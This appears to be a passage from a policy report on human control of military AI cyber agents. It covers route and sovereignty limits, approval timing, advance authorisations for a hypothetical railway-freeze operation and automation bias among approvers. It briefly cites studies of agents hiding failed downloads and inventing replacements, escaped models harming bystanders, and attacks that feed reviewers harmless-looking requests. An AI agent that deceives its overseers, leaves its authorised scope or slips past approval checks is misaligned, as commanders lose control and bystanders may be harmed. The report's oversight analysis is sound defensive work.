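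Suppose Britain plans to send an AI agent through a server in a third state and asks France for intelligence about the network beyond it. British lawyers see no breach of international law, but French lawyers may think the operation violates the third state's sovereignty and that France would knowingly be helping Britain do so. If France withholds the intelligence, the British approver has to decide with less information, perhaps without learning that a hospital uses the network.

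Partners could avoid this by following the strictest interpretation among them, though one cautious member could then block many operations. They could instead let each country opt out of the parts it considers unlawful, which is roughly how SCEPVA works, but the coalition may then keep giving the doubtful tasks to the member with the loosest rules. The others may escape legal responsibility if they take no part in those tasks, but if they asked for the effect and benefited from it, they will struggle to convince the third state that they were not responsible.

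Lawyers from each partner should therefore review the planned route together before anyone asks for approval. They need to agree on which machines the agent may enter and which partner would have to withdraw if the agent went elsewhere, but they do not need to settle the meaning of sovereignty. At the same meeting, they can establish whether they all consider the effect an "attack", since the partners' precautions may depend on the answer.

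### When an agent chooses its own route

The planners of Operation Glowing Symphony could list the countries involved because people had chosen the target accounts in advance. An AI agent that chooses its path as it goes may enter networks in a country that nobody considered. Pouw and Pijpers, writing for the Lieber Institute, warn that AI can act across several jurisdictions in ways people cannot track.

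The agent may not detect that it has crossed a border. Databases that match internet addresses to countries often record where a company registered an address, which may not be where the machine is. Cloud companies also keep copies of the same data in several countries and move work between data centres.

Response times can partly verify where a machine is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that replies within four milliseconds, two each way, can be at most 400 kilometres away. For a test run from Brussels, that rules out another continent, but the possible area still includes parts of Britain, France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. A nearby relay could also reply in place of a machine much further away.

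Small error rates add up over a long route. Suppose an agent identifies the right country 98 per cent of the time and enters 40 machines. If the errors are independent, the chance that it places all 40 correctly is 45 per cent (0.98⁴⁰). Many mistakes would be harmless, because the true location would also be a permitted country. Real errors would probably cluster, though, because an agent that misjudged one machine at a cloud company might misjudge all of that company's machines.

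A command can limit where the agent goes in four main ways.

**A list of permitted countries** is the simplest option. The agent may enter machines only in those countries and must treat an unknown location as forbidden. This suits a planned route, but if a machine's location is recorded wrongly, the agent could still enter a country that isn't on the list. A list of approved machines, like the one in the railway plan, is safer.

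**Making the agent stop before it enters each new country's networks** gives a person time to consult the foreign ministry. Like any other approval step, this slows the operation and requires a working communications link. The agent also has to detect when it is about to cross a border, so it should stop whenever it cannot tell which country a system is in.

**Notice afterwards** keeps the operation secret and avoids delay, but the host government can only complain. The command also needs a reliable record of where the agent went. An agent that reports as little as possible and then deletes itself, as the Army wanted from ECHOTRIBBLE, might leave no such record. Cyber Command's lapse in communication in 2016 suggests that a named official should have to send the notice by a fixed deadline.

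**Standing consent between allies** works like an advance authorisation from another government. An ally might let the agent pass through certain servers on its territory, as long as the agent causes no effect there and the command reports each entry within an hour. The agreement should have an expiry date, name the version of the agent it covers and let the ally withdraw at any time. It would cover only that ally's territory. Even there, the ally's defence ministry might have no power under its own law to let foreigners into a private company's machines.

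| Method | What the host government gets | Where it fails | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted countries | Protection if it is not on the list | The agent misjudges a location | Routes that planners know in advance |
| Stop at each new border | A chance to be asked | No link, or a border the agent does not notice | Slow operations with a live connection |
| Notice afterwards | Information, but no choice | Missing records or a forgotten notice | Accidental entries |
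| Standing consent | A say in the terms and a right to withdraw | Terms too vague, or machines the ally cannot speak for | Allied territory |

Most operations would need a combination of approaches. Standing consent can cover allied territory, and a list of approved machines can cover everywhere else, with the agent stopping if it is in doubt. Notifying a country afterwards is a sensible response to a mistake, but a command that plans to rely on this is in effect choosing not to ask for consent.

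### The rented server and the borrowed login

The best option is probably to stop using the third-state server. The command could run the operation from an ally's territory, with that ally's standing consent, or from its own. The adversary would be more suspicious of traffic from those places, so the agent might be easier to detect. But the command would no longer risk a dispute with a country that has no part in the conflict.

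Asking the third state for permission would be legally safer, but its government might refuse or warn the adversary. If the ministers decide to use the server without asking, they should first read the third state's published position on sovereignty, if it has one. The agent should stay on the one rented machine in that country and should not copy itself to neighbouring machines or cause any effects in the country. The foreign ministry should prepare an explanation that it can deliver within hours if the police find the server.

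The ally needs to consent to the use of its login for sabotage, because its intelligence service may have shared the login only for spying. Someone above the intelligence service should make that decision, because the ally's government could share responsibility for what follows. The consent should specify the six-hour limit, the dates and the use of an AI agent, and allow the ally to withdraw until shortly before the freeze. If the ally shares France's interpretation, it may refuse because of the server in a third state, which is another reason to move the operation elsewhere.

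The ally could instead carry out the freeze itself, much as NATO members voluntarily provide cyber effects. It would then control the risk to its own source. But if the ceasefire talks moved to Wednesday, the command's ministers could ask the ally to call off the freeze, not order it to.

Even if the agent keeps to these limits on its route, the freeze could reach a fourth country within seconds if the booking software automatically copies its data to a backup there. Planners therefore need to find out where the army's data goes before the ministers approve the freeze. If the agent can disconnect the backup without entering the fourth country, it should do so before starting the freeze.

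## When the operation moves faster than people can decide

A person can approve an action only while the choice is still open. The decision window is the time between the moment a choice arises and the moment it is too late to matter. Human approval is possible only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(brief) + *t*(consult) + *t*(decide) < *W*

where *W* is the length of the window. Noticing ends when the right person sees the request, and deciding ends when the answer reaches the agent.

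Suppose the agent in the railway operation reaches the booking software and requests permission to freeze it. The duty officer notices the request after 5 minutes, and staff take another 15 to brief the commander. The foreign ministry and the intelligence service take an hour to answer. The commander then takes 10 minutes to decide and send the order. The total of 90 minutes is quick enough if the agent can stay hidden until the next night, but not if an administrator will reset the passwords in 40 minutes.

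Consultation takes two-thirds of the 90 minutes, so replacing the commander with software would save very little time. Eubank made a similar distinction in April 2026 between human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Some operations seem too fast for people because the organisation is slow, and a liaison officer with the power to decide may be enough to fix that.

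### More requests than reviewers

Even if a person could review each request within its window, requests can arrive faster than people can review them. If *r* requests arrive per hour and each takes *s* hours to review, every hour brings *r* × *s* hours of work, so the command needs more than *r* × *s* reviewers. Suppose the agents defending a large military network send 400 requests an hour, and each takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours, to review. The command needs more than 20 reviewers (400 × 0.05). Five reviewers would have 300 minutes between them each hour, or 45 seconds per request.

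If the five reviewers each take three minutes per request, they finish 100 requests an hour and fall behind by 300. A request that arrives at the end of the first hour waits three hours before anybody opens it.

Exactly 20 reviewers would also fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot work ahead during quiet spells. In the standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and variable review times, a request waits a little over two minutes on average with 21 reviewers and about eight seconds with 25. At about five people per seat, covering 21 seats around the clock takes roughly 105 people. Attacks come in more concentrated bursts than the model assumes, so waits would be longest when the network was in most danger.

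The adversary also has some control over *r*. If harmless probes trigger approval requests, the adversary can send thousands of probes so that the request to respond to the real intrusion is delayed in the queue.

Defensive AI tools also increase the number of decisions people have to make. Captain Ryan Brown, who works on the Army's main platform for defensive cyber data, said in the U.S. Army's *Speed as a Weapon* that a new AI tool lets soldiers concentrate on how to intercept threats it has already found instead of digging for them. Brown said it "empowers one analyst to act as many". An analyst who finds as many threats as ten people used to find must also decide how to respond to each one.

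Ceder reported Eubank as saying that six months' analytic work could be done in two days, which is about 90 times faster. The task is unclear, and analysing data is different from responding to an attack, so the figure does not mean that decision windows have shrunk by the same factor. But a commander who used to get two such analyses a year could now get one every two days.

### How fast intruders move

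The best public measurements of intrusion speed come from CrowdStrike, a security company. CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to another system, a period called "breakout time". It described this as 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Salivio (2026) reported in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that data theft in one intrusion began within four minutes of access.

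Suppose an analyst takes six minutes to notice, understand and approve a request to disconnect an infected laptop. That is well within the average breakout time, but 13 times as long as the fastest intruder took to break out. A commander deciding whether to require approval would need to know what share of intruders break out in under six minutes, which can't be worked out from the average.

CrowdStrike sells fast detection and response, so it benefits if customers worry about speed. It also measured criminals, who often want to steal something and leave, whereas a state's spies may wait for months. And disconnecting three machines is still worthwhile after breakout, when the intruder has moved beyond the first one.

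On 27 April 2026 the US Army invited executives from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to a half-day exercise at the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reported that the scenario was set in 2027, during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In it, an adversary used AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of attacks, which adapted to the Army's defences too quickly for people to keep up.

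This was a discussion rather than a simulation. Each executive suggested how to respond, and officers asked questions. The organisers had assumed that the attacks would outpace human defenders, so the exercise is not evidence that they would. Some of the companies also sell automated defences.

The exercise showed that the Army had no rule for when agents could act alone. Eubank told staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might accept more risk from agents during a wartime barrage than in peacetime.

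It also led to a programme called Project ARDIS (ARDS in some reports). Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. Project Griffin would let detection agents respond to attacks. Panoptic Junction, an existing system that identifies threats, would become able to act on them. The Army is also considering agents that deceive intruders. The last project would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers.

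Griffin is the most relevant to human approval. The Army asked companies to submit proposals by 27 August and may invite up to seven to pitch. DefenseScoop reported that the agents would have seven kinds of response, from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws, and that administrators would set "confidence thresholds" controlling which responses the agents could use. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, said the Army was responding "at the human speed" and needed to respond at machine speed.

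A confidence threshold stops an agent from acting when its confidence is too low, but it does not limit how much harm an action can do. An agent could calculate a 99 per cent probability that a server is infected without having any data showing that surgeons are using it. The Army would therefore need a separate limit based on what each machine is for.

### Defence and planned attack

The speed argument is strongest for containment on a force's own network. The force may have only seconds to respond, the damage continues while an analyst decides, and the force can usually reconnect a machine that an agent disconnects by mistake.

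The need for speed does not justify every defensive action. A temporary firewall block may be useless if it comes a minute late, but a software patch can usually wait for an engineer to test it, and a bad patch can stop a system from working. The two should not have the same rule merely because Project Griffin includes both.

Electricity grids are an extreme case. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a power company that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading, which is too fast for any approval process. Even then, the software may only isolate parts of the network, reroute or block traffic, and deceive the intruder. It needs a person's authorisation to change the settings of the relays that protect equipment or to operate physical switches.

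In a planned attack, the state usually chooses the timing, so the command can get the ministers' decision before the agent is in place. If a planner waits until an hour before the login expires to ask for approval, that delay causes most of the urgency.

Some decisions within an offensive operation still have very short windows. If one of the army's administrators logs in to the machine the agent is using, the agent may have seconds to hide or leave. Planners can safely let it leave without asking, because the command mainly loses an opportunity by withdrawing early. In a war, a target may also appear only briefly. A missile unit, for example, might connect to a network for ten minutes before moving. Commanders can foresee that kind of target, even if they don't know when it will appear, so they can decide in advance what an agent may do to it.

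Striking back at an attacker is harder to classify. It may look like defence, but it takes effect on somebody else's network.

### MonsterMind and automatic retaliation

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, told *Wired* magazine about an NSA programme called MonsterMind. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) quoted the article, which described a system "in the works" that would automate the search for the beginnings of a foreign cyber attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that the software would look for internet traffic patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks. Older systems could already detect malicious software and block it on arrival, but MonsterMind would also counterattack without human involvement.

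Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes him imagining someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia: "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

The public account of MonsterMind comes from Snowden, and it is unclear whether the NSA ever finished or used the system. But the danger he described applies to any system that fires back automatically. If such a system identified the true attacker 99 per cent of the time and fired back 500 times a year, it would hit about five innocent parties a year. An adversary that understood the rule could also deliberately route an attack through a hospital in a country it wanted to provoke, so that the system fired on the hospital.

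Speed is also a weak reason for automatic retaliation. Once the defender has blocked an attack at the edge of its own network, it has time to find out who owns the attacking machine. The exception is an attack too large to block, which the defender may be able to stop only at its source. Even then, the defender could first ask the source network's owner or the host government to shut the machine down.

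Project Griffin, as the Army has described it, differs from MonsterMind because its agents would act through the Army's own security tools. That difference could gradually disappear if the Army added responses that reached further out. An agent may also attack bystanders without being tricked by an adversary, as Just Security noted of OpenAI's escaped models.

### If a rival removes its people first

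Many supporters of automation think adversaries will not wait for human approval, so a force that waits will lose. Dotterrer and colleagues warn that defenders who delay give the initiative to "opponents who face no comparable constraints". Pugh has said the Army would be at a disadvantage if it did not match its adversaries' use of AI.

This is a good argument for faster containment. If an adversary's agents can spread through a network in seconds, the defender has less time to respond, whatever its own policy is. It is a much weaker argument for launching attacks without approval, because a faster adversary does not reduce the time a minister has to decide whether a railway is an acceptable target.

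Little public evidence shows that rivals have removed people from their most important decisions. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China, people still chose the targets and approved the move from surveying to attacking. Rivals also have a selfish reason to keep some control, since an attack can hurt the state that launches it. NotPetya, which has been attributed to Russia, damaged a Russian state company. But a state can't easily verify whether its rival keeps a human in the loop, so each may automate out of fear that the other already has.

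The danger is greatest if each side automates responses that reach into the other's networks. Suppose two states each program their systems to disrupt only 80 per cent as many machines as they think they have lost. If both count correctly, the exchange dies out. An attack on 10 machines leads to a response against 8, then 6.4, and the total disrupted never exceeds 50.

Now suppose each side overestimates its losses by half, perhaps because it counts machines that its own defences switched off. Although both governments programmed their systems to de-escalate, each response is then 1.2 times as large as the one before (0.8 × 1.5), and the thirtieth disrupts nearly 2,400 machines. At two seconds per response, thirty responses take a minute, less time than either side would need to brief a duty officer.

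These numbers are invented, and nobody has publicly documented two automated cyber systems escalating like this. Financial markets are a partial comparison. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a collapse in American share prices within minutes, and prices in one major futures market began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Two hostile states have no exchange above them to order a pause, so each would have to build pauses into its own system.

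Purely defensive actions can also be misread. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that isolating a substation in one country may disrupt a neighbour's grid and look hostile. They recommend that countries agree on notifications, communication channels and common terms beforehand. Neighbours that share a grid have good reason to do this. An adversary might not believe a message sent during a crisis, but a telephone line costs so little to maintain that it is still worth having.

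Pugh suggests giving agents more freedom in wartime, and *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) similarly proposes that authority should move between people and machines as tempo, uncertainty and escalation risk change. A related problem with both proposals is that all three tend to rise together in a crisis, so the faster tempo is a reason to give the agent more authority just when the higher escalation risk is a reason to give it less.

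Commanders could resolve this by letting agents disconnect more kinds of machine on their own network in wartime, while requiring more senior approval for any effect outside it. A named official should decide when the wartime rules begin, because agents that made this decision could expand their own powers. The rules should lapse after a few days unless that official renews them.

### Options when approval cannot arrive in time

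An agent that stops by default waits a fixed period for approval and abandons the action if nobody answers. This suits offensive operations, where doing nothing usually means only a missed opportunity. It is risky in defence because the intruder keeps working during the wait.

An agent can instead act at once and report afterwards, which suits containment that people can easily reverse. The deadline for the report should depend on how quickly a mistake would cause harm. If the agent disconnects a hospital terminal, somebody should hear about it within a minute or two, whereas a report about a clerk's laptop can wait until morning. The force might also make some blocks expire unless a person renews them, although an intruder who knows the time limit could wait for the block to end.

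With a human on the loop, the damage an agent can do before that person intervenes is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the person's reaction time. If an agent mistakenly disconnects two machines a second and the analyst takes 90 seconds to notice and stop it, 180 machines go offline. Limiting the agent to ten disconnections a minute would reduce that to 15. Such a limit is often more practical than making the analyst faster, but it would also slow the response to a real, widespread attack.

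Advance authorisation lets officials decide while they still have time to think, but they have to do so before they know the circumstances. The moral case for setting limits beforehand applies here only if the limits are specific enough that someone has actually chosen what the agent does.

### The authority vacuum

Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that a system has in practice acted without authority if it acts by default and finishes before the person nominally supervising it can intervene. Oktenli calls this an "authority vacuum", in which the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision".

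Oktenli's essay proposes a mechanism outside the AI model that checks whether the agent has permission to act, ideally with hardware the agent cannot control. An adversary may be able to trick the model into believing an attack is a drill, but the same trick would not change the external check. Oktenli does not want to slow all agents down to human speed, because an adversary would not do the same.

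Before a high-stakes action, the agent would pause for a limited time and abort if permission did not arrive. Its autonomy would also depend on what the action affected. It might collect more data by itself but need a person's approval for anything that risked irreversible harm. In each case, it could act, hand the decision to a person, hold, or abort.

Aborting when nobody answers is a sensible default for offensive operations, but it is dangerous for defensive ones. If an agent drops its request to isolate an infected server because all the analysts are busy, the intruder stays. An attacker could cause this by flooding the analysts with requests. For containment on its own network, a force should often let the agent act when nobody answers.

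The external check is also easier to build on the command's own network, where it can be placed in a firewall that the agent does not control. On an adversary's network, the adversary owns all the hardware. The command can still put a check on its own server, which sends the agent its instructions, but this would not stop an agent that had already moved elsewhere and could act without further instructions.

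Oktenli also warns that an agent can cause serious harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Tying autonomy to the importance of the target does not fully solve this, because every step may involve an unimportant machine. A cumulative limit would help, such as letting an agent disconnect any office laptop but no more than 20 in a day without asking.

An action can be authorised even if it finishes before anyone can intervene. If a commander has approved disconnecting infected laptops and the agent disconnects one in half a second, the commander made that decision in advance. The vacuum exists when the agent does something that nobody approved beforehand and nobody could stop at the time. A good advance authorisation can fill it, but a vague one leaves it in place and makes it harder to notice.

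### What an advance authorisation should contain

Yazdinejad and colleagues offer a useful starting point, which they call an autonomy envelope. It lists the actions that software may take without approval, the equipment and effects that are off limits, how long its actions may last, and what it should do if its sensors fail or its confidence drops. Their paper is about protecting civilian infrastructure. A military authorisation also has to deal with foreign territory and with logins that the force may be able to use only once. It should specify the following:

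- **Targets.** Name the machines, or define them by owner and purpose, and list nearby systems that the agent must not touch.
- **Permitted effects.** Name the action, how far it may go and how many times the agent may use it. Permission to disconnect a machine should not include permission to wipe it.
- **Places.** List the countries and networks the agent may enter, and require it to stay out of any machine it cannot locate.
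- **Duration.** Set one limit for how long the authorisation is valid and another for how long each effect may last. Without the second, an agent could start an indefinite outage a minute before its authority expired.
- **Spending of access.** State which logins and undisclosed software flaws the agent may use up, since causing an effect may expose them.
- **Stop conditions.** State what makes the agent stop without being told, such as an effect on an unlisted machine, and what it should do next.
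- **Revocation.** Name the people who can cancel the authorisation, and how quickly the order would reach the agent. If it might never arrive, the authorisation should be much shorter.

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that the agent must hand over to a person if any one of four things happens: it has acted for longer than a set time *T*, its confidence falls below a threshold, or either the estimated risk or the effects on outsiders rise above thresholds of their own. While it waits, it can do less than before. This is better than a confidence threshold alone, because even a very confident agent would have to stop if it was about to harm outsiders. Yazdinejad and colleagues give no values for the thresholds and report no test, so each force would have to find its own values by practising on realistic networks.

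Only someone with the power to approve an action on the day should be able to authorise it in advance. Otherwise, a commander who needs two ministers' consent to freeze a railway's software could avoid asking them by approving a class of such actions a month earlier.

### An authorisation for the railway operation

The ministers sign this authorisation on Monday afternoon, and the ceasefire talks are due on Thursday. The command has stopped using the rented server in the third state and will work from one in the ally's country, with the ally's consent.

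1. The agent may enter only the machines on the attached list. It may affect only the army's booking accounts, and must leave the civilian railway's accounts and signals alone.
2. It may freeze the army's booking screens once, for up to six hours. It may not delete or change bookings, or lock out administrators.
3. It may operate only from the approved server in the ally's country and on listed machines in the adversary's country. If it cannot confirm where a machine is, it must stay out.
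4. Before the freeze, it must disconnect the automatic backup to the fourth country without entering that country's networks. If it cannot, it must not start the freeze.
5. The commander must confirm the freeze between 01:00 and 02:00 on Tuesday. If no confirmation arrives by 02:00, the agent withdraws.
6. The freeze must end by 08:00, when this authorisation expires. A timer must end it even if the command has lost contact with the agent.
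7. The operation may use up the ally's login, but no other login and no undisclosed software flaw. The agent must leave no access behind.
8. The agent must end the freeze and withdraw if civilian bookings fail, if the freeze reaches an unlisted machine, or if it loses contact with the command for ten minutes.
9. Either minister, the head of government, the commander or the ally's named official may cancel the operation through the duty officer, who must be able to stop the agent within one minute. Only the two ministers together may authorise it again.
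10. This authorisation covers only the version of the agent that the engineer has tested.

The agent can move between listed machines and withdraw without asking for approval, because it may have only seconds to decide. The commander still decides whether to start the freeze, and has an hour to do so. The commander can withhold confirmation if news of the flooded town arrives at 01:30, or end the freeze early if it arrives at 03:00. The intelligence service and the foreign ministry can still suspend the operation for 12 hours, but the suspension would run past 08:00, so the ministers would have to sign again.

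These terms will sometimes stop an operation that everyone wanted. If the link fails at 01:55, before the commander has confirmed, the agent withdraws and the army books its trains as usual on Tuesday morning. The command can ask the ministers for another night if the login still works and the talks are far enough away.

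## Checking that the human really decides

Suppose the commander in the railway operation confirms the freeze at 01:20 on Tuesday. Anyone who later reads the log can see that the right person agreed within the permitted hour, but not whether that person considered the decision.

### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. Errors in the automated tracking and identification systems contributed, and so did the crews' established practice of leaving the automated settings on. The bias is stronger when a system is usually right, because people learn that checking rarely finds an error. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*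 (Bode, 2025) adds that people defer more under the pressure typical of war, and that a person placed at the end of the process may be "ornamental rather than meaningful".

Overload has a similar effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with AI agents, and weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

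The approver may also depend on a summary that the agent wrote about itself. In tests reported in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), most agents that failed to download a file hid the failure from the user, and many made up a replacement. Honest summaries can be poor too. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or added errors. An adversary could also exploit the approver's reliance on summaries, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that present reviewers with harmless-looking ones.

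Social pressure on the commander is harder to measure. By 01:20 two ministers have signed, an ally has risked its login and a dozen tired people are waiting. The commander will have to explain a refusal, but probably not an approval.

### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. After some practice, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

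People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. But changing an answer was often right, so these rates are a better measure of the advice's influence than of error.

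In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as AI background and practice scores.

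Both groups also seemed to reject correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds suggests that it includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues blame the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly on a crew that rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

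The cadets are similar to future cyber officers, but their task was different. They could check the advice against the shape of a wing, whereas an officer approving the freeze cannot look at the adversary's network. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when the machine raises no alarm, an error that matters more to an analyst supervising a defensive agent. The public took the survey three years before the cadets did, so military training may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

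Software developers who supervise coding agents do work closer to a cyber officer's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

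Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Adding the human testers would have raised this to only 89.6 per cent, because they caught just six commands that the check missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making automatic approval the default. The testers also had no real project to lose, and an officer would presumably take more care with a real railway. The decline over a session is still worrying for a command whose shifts last all night. Anthropic's users approve nearly every individual permission request but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which gives some support for asking a commander to approve the list of machines as a whole. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

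Better information helps the human decide. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an office agent. Half the requests were unsafe, many of them because of an earlier step. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had forbidden it to share. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

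| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2 per cent | 85.8 per cent | 33 seconds |

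Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people with either of the two fullest displays approved 7 unsafe requests out of 30.

The volunteers were not officers, and unsafe requests would not make up half of those a real officer receives. But a cyber approver also judges written requests from an agent, and the railway operation could go wrong in the same way. The agent might ask to freeze an approved army account after an earlier step had linked that account to the civilian timetable.

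In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed anything wrong. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and did not check what it produced. Cyber officers have similar expertise, which may not protect them, but they have more reason to expect deception, at least when the agent is working inside an adversary's network.

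No published experiment seems to have tested serving cyber officers as they approve an AI agent's attack, so a force would have to test its own officers. The closest evidence on security staff is mostly about their opinions. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), for example, over-reliance on language models was a central concern.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that required or recommended a human check on government algorithms, such as tools that advise judges on sentencing. Green found little evidence that people can carry out the checks these policies describe. People often defer to bad recommendations, and when they overrule the algorithm, they tend to make the result worse. Explaining a wrong recommendation can even make people trust it more.

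Green also argues that such rules can do harm by making faulty systems acceptable. An official who would never let a bad algorithm decide alone may adopt it once a person has to sign off. If it then fails, the person who signed takes the blame. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief's department had chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

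A military command might buy an agent that sometimes leaves its approved network, and answer every objection by saying that a human approves the effect. That answer gives little assurance unless the command knows how many faulty requests the human catches.

The cadets' results give some support to the idea that training helps, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills an overseer needs, and recommend rotating people and preserving their skills. Li and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of participants in one group became more cautious after experiencing a simulated attack, but this figure is self-reported.

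Designers can also make people form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer designs without this step. That preference is less of a problem for an army than for a software company, because an army can order its officers to use a system they dislike.

Independent evidence is a stronger safeguard, because an approver who has only the agent's report can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true. In the railway operation, the ally's intelligence service could separately confirm that the listed accounts belong to the army.

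The approver also needs the power to refuse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a proposal that effective overseers need this power along with enough knowledge, control over their own conduct and the right motivation. A commander who has been awake for 20 hours may be too tired to concentrate, even with the authority to refuse. Judges have long been free to ignore sentencing algorithms, but Green presents evidence that this freedom did not reliably improve their decisions.

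Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, so these replies do not refute Green's argument. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human check works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. A force that tests its approvers would have the evidence, even if it did not meet the other two requirements.

### Testing the approver

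Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to assess oversight. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer has been trained and that a stop button exists. The other is an empirical test, in which the overseer works with the system while somebody counts the errors they catch. Their paper concerns the EU's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, but armed forces face the same choice. The checklist is cheaper, but an officer could pass it despite missing nearly every dangerous request.

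A force could test its approvers in five steps:

1. Inspect the request. It should state the exact action, its extent and duration, the limit it must stay within and who else depends on the system. At least one important fact should come from a source the agent cannot alter, and anything unknown should appear as unknown.
2. Ask the approver to explain it without notes. They should be able to describe what will happen, who could be harmed, what would make them refuse and how to stop the agent.
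3. Record refusals and the time each decision takes.
4. Plant faulty requests among the real ones, with a block that prevents the agent from carrying them out.
5. Rehearse stopping the agent, without warning.

The explanation matters because people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which a new display of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

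The right refusal rate depends on how many requests are sound, so no single rate is correct. Patterns are more informative, such as one officer never refusing while colleagues with similar requests do, or refusals stopping halfway through the shift. Approval times are useful mainly for catching approvals that were too fast. If a file takes three minutes to read, an officer who approved it after 20 seconds did not read it. A slow approval proves little, because the officer may have been on the telephone.

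*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring people to give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements. This reduces the social advantage of agreeing.

The planted requests should resemble real ones and include faults hidden in earlier steps. In some, a senior officer should press for a quick answer. The force must also count how many sound requests the approver refuses, because an approver who refused everything would catch every fault.

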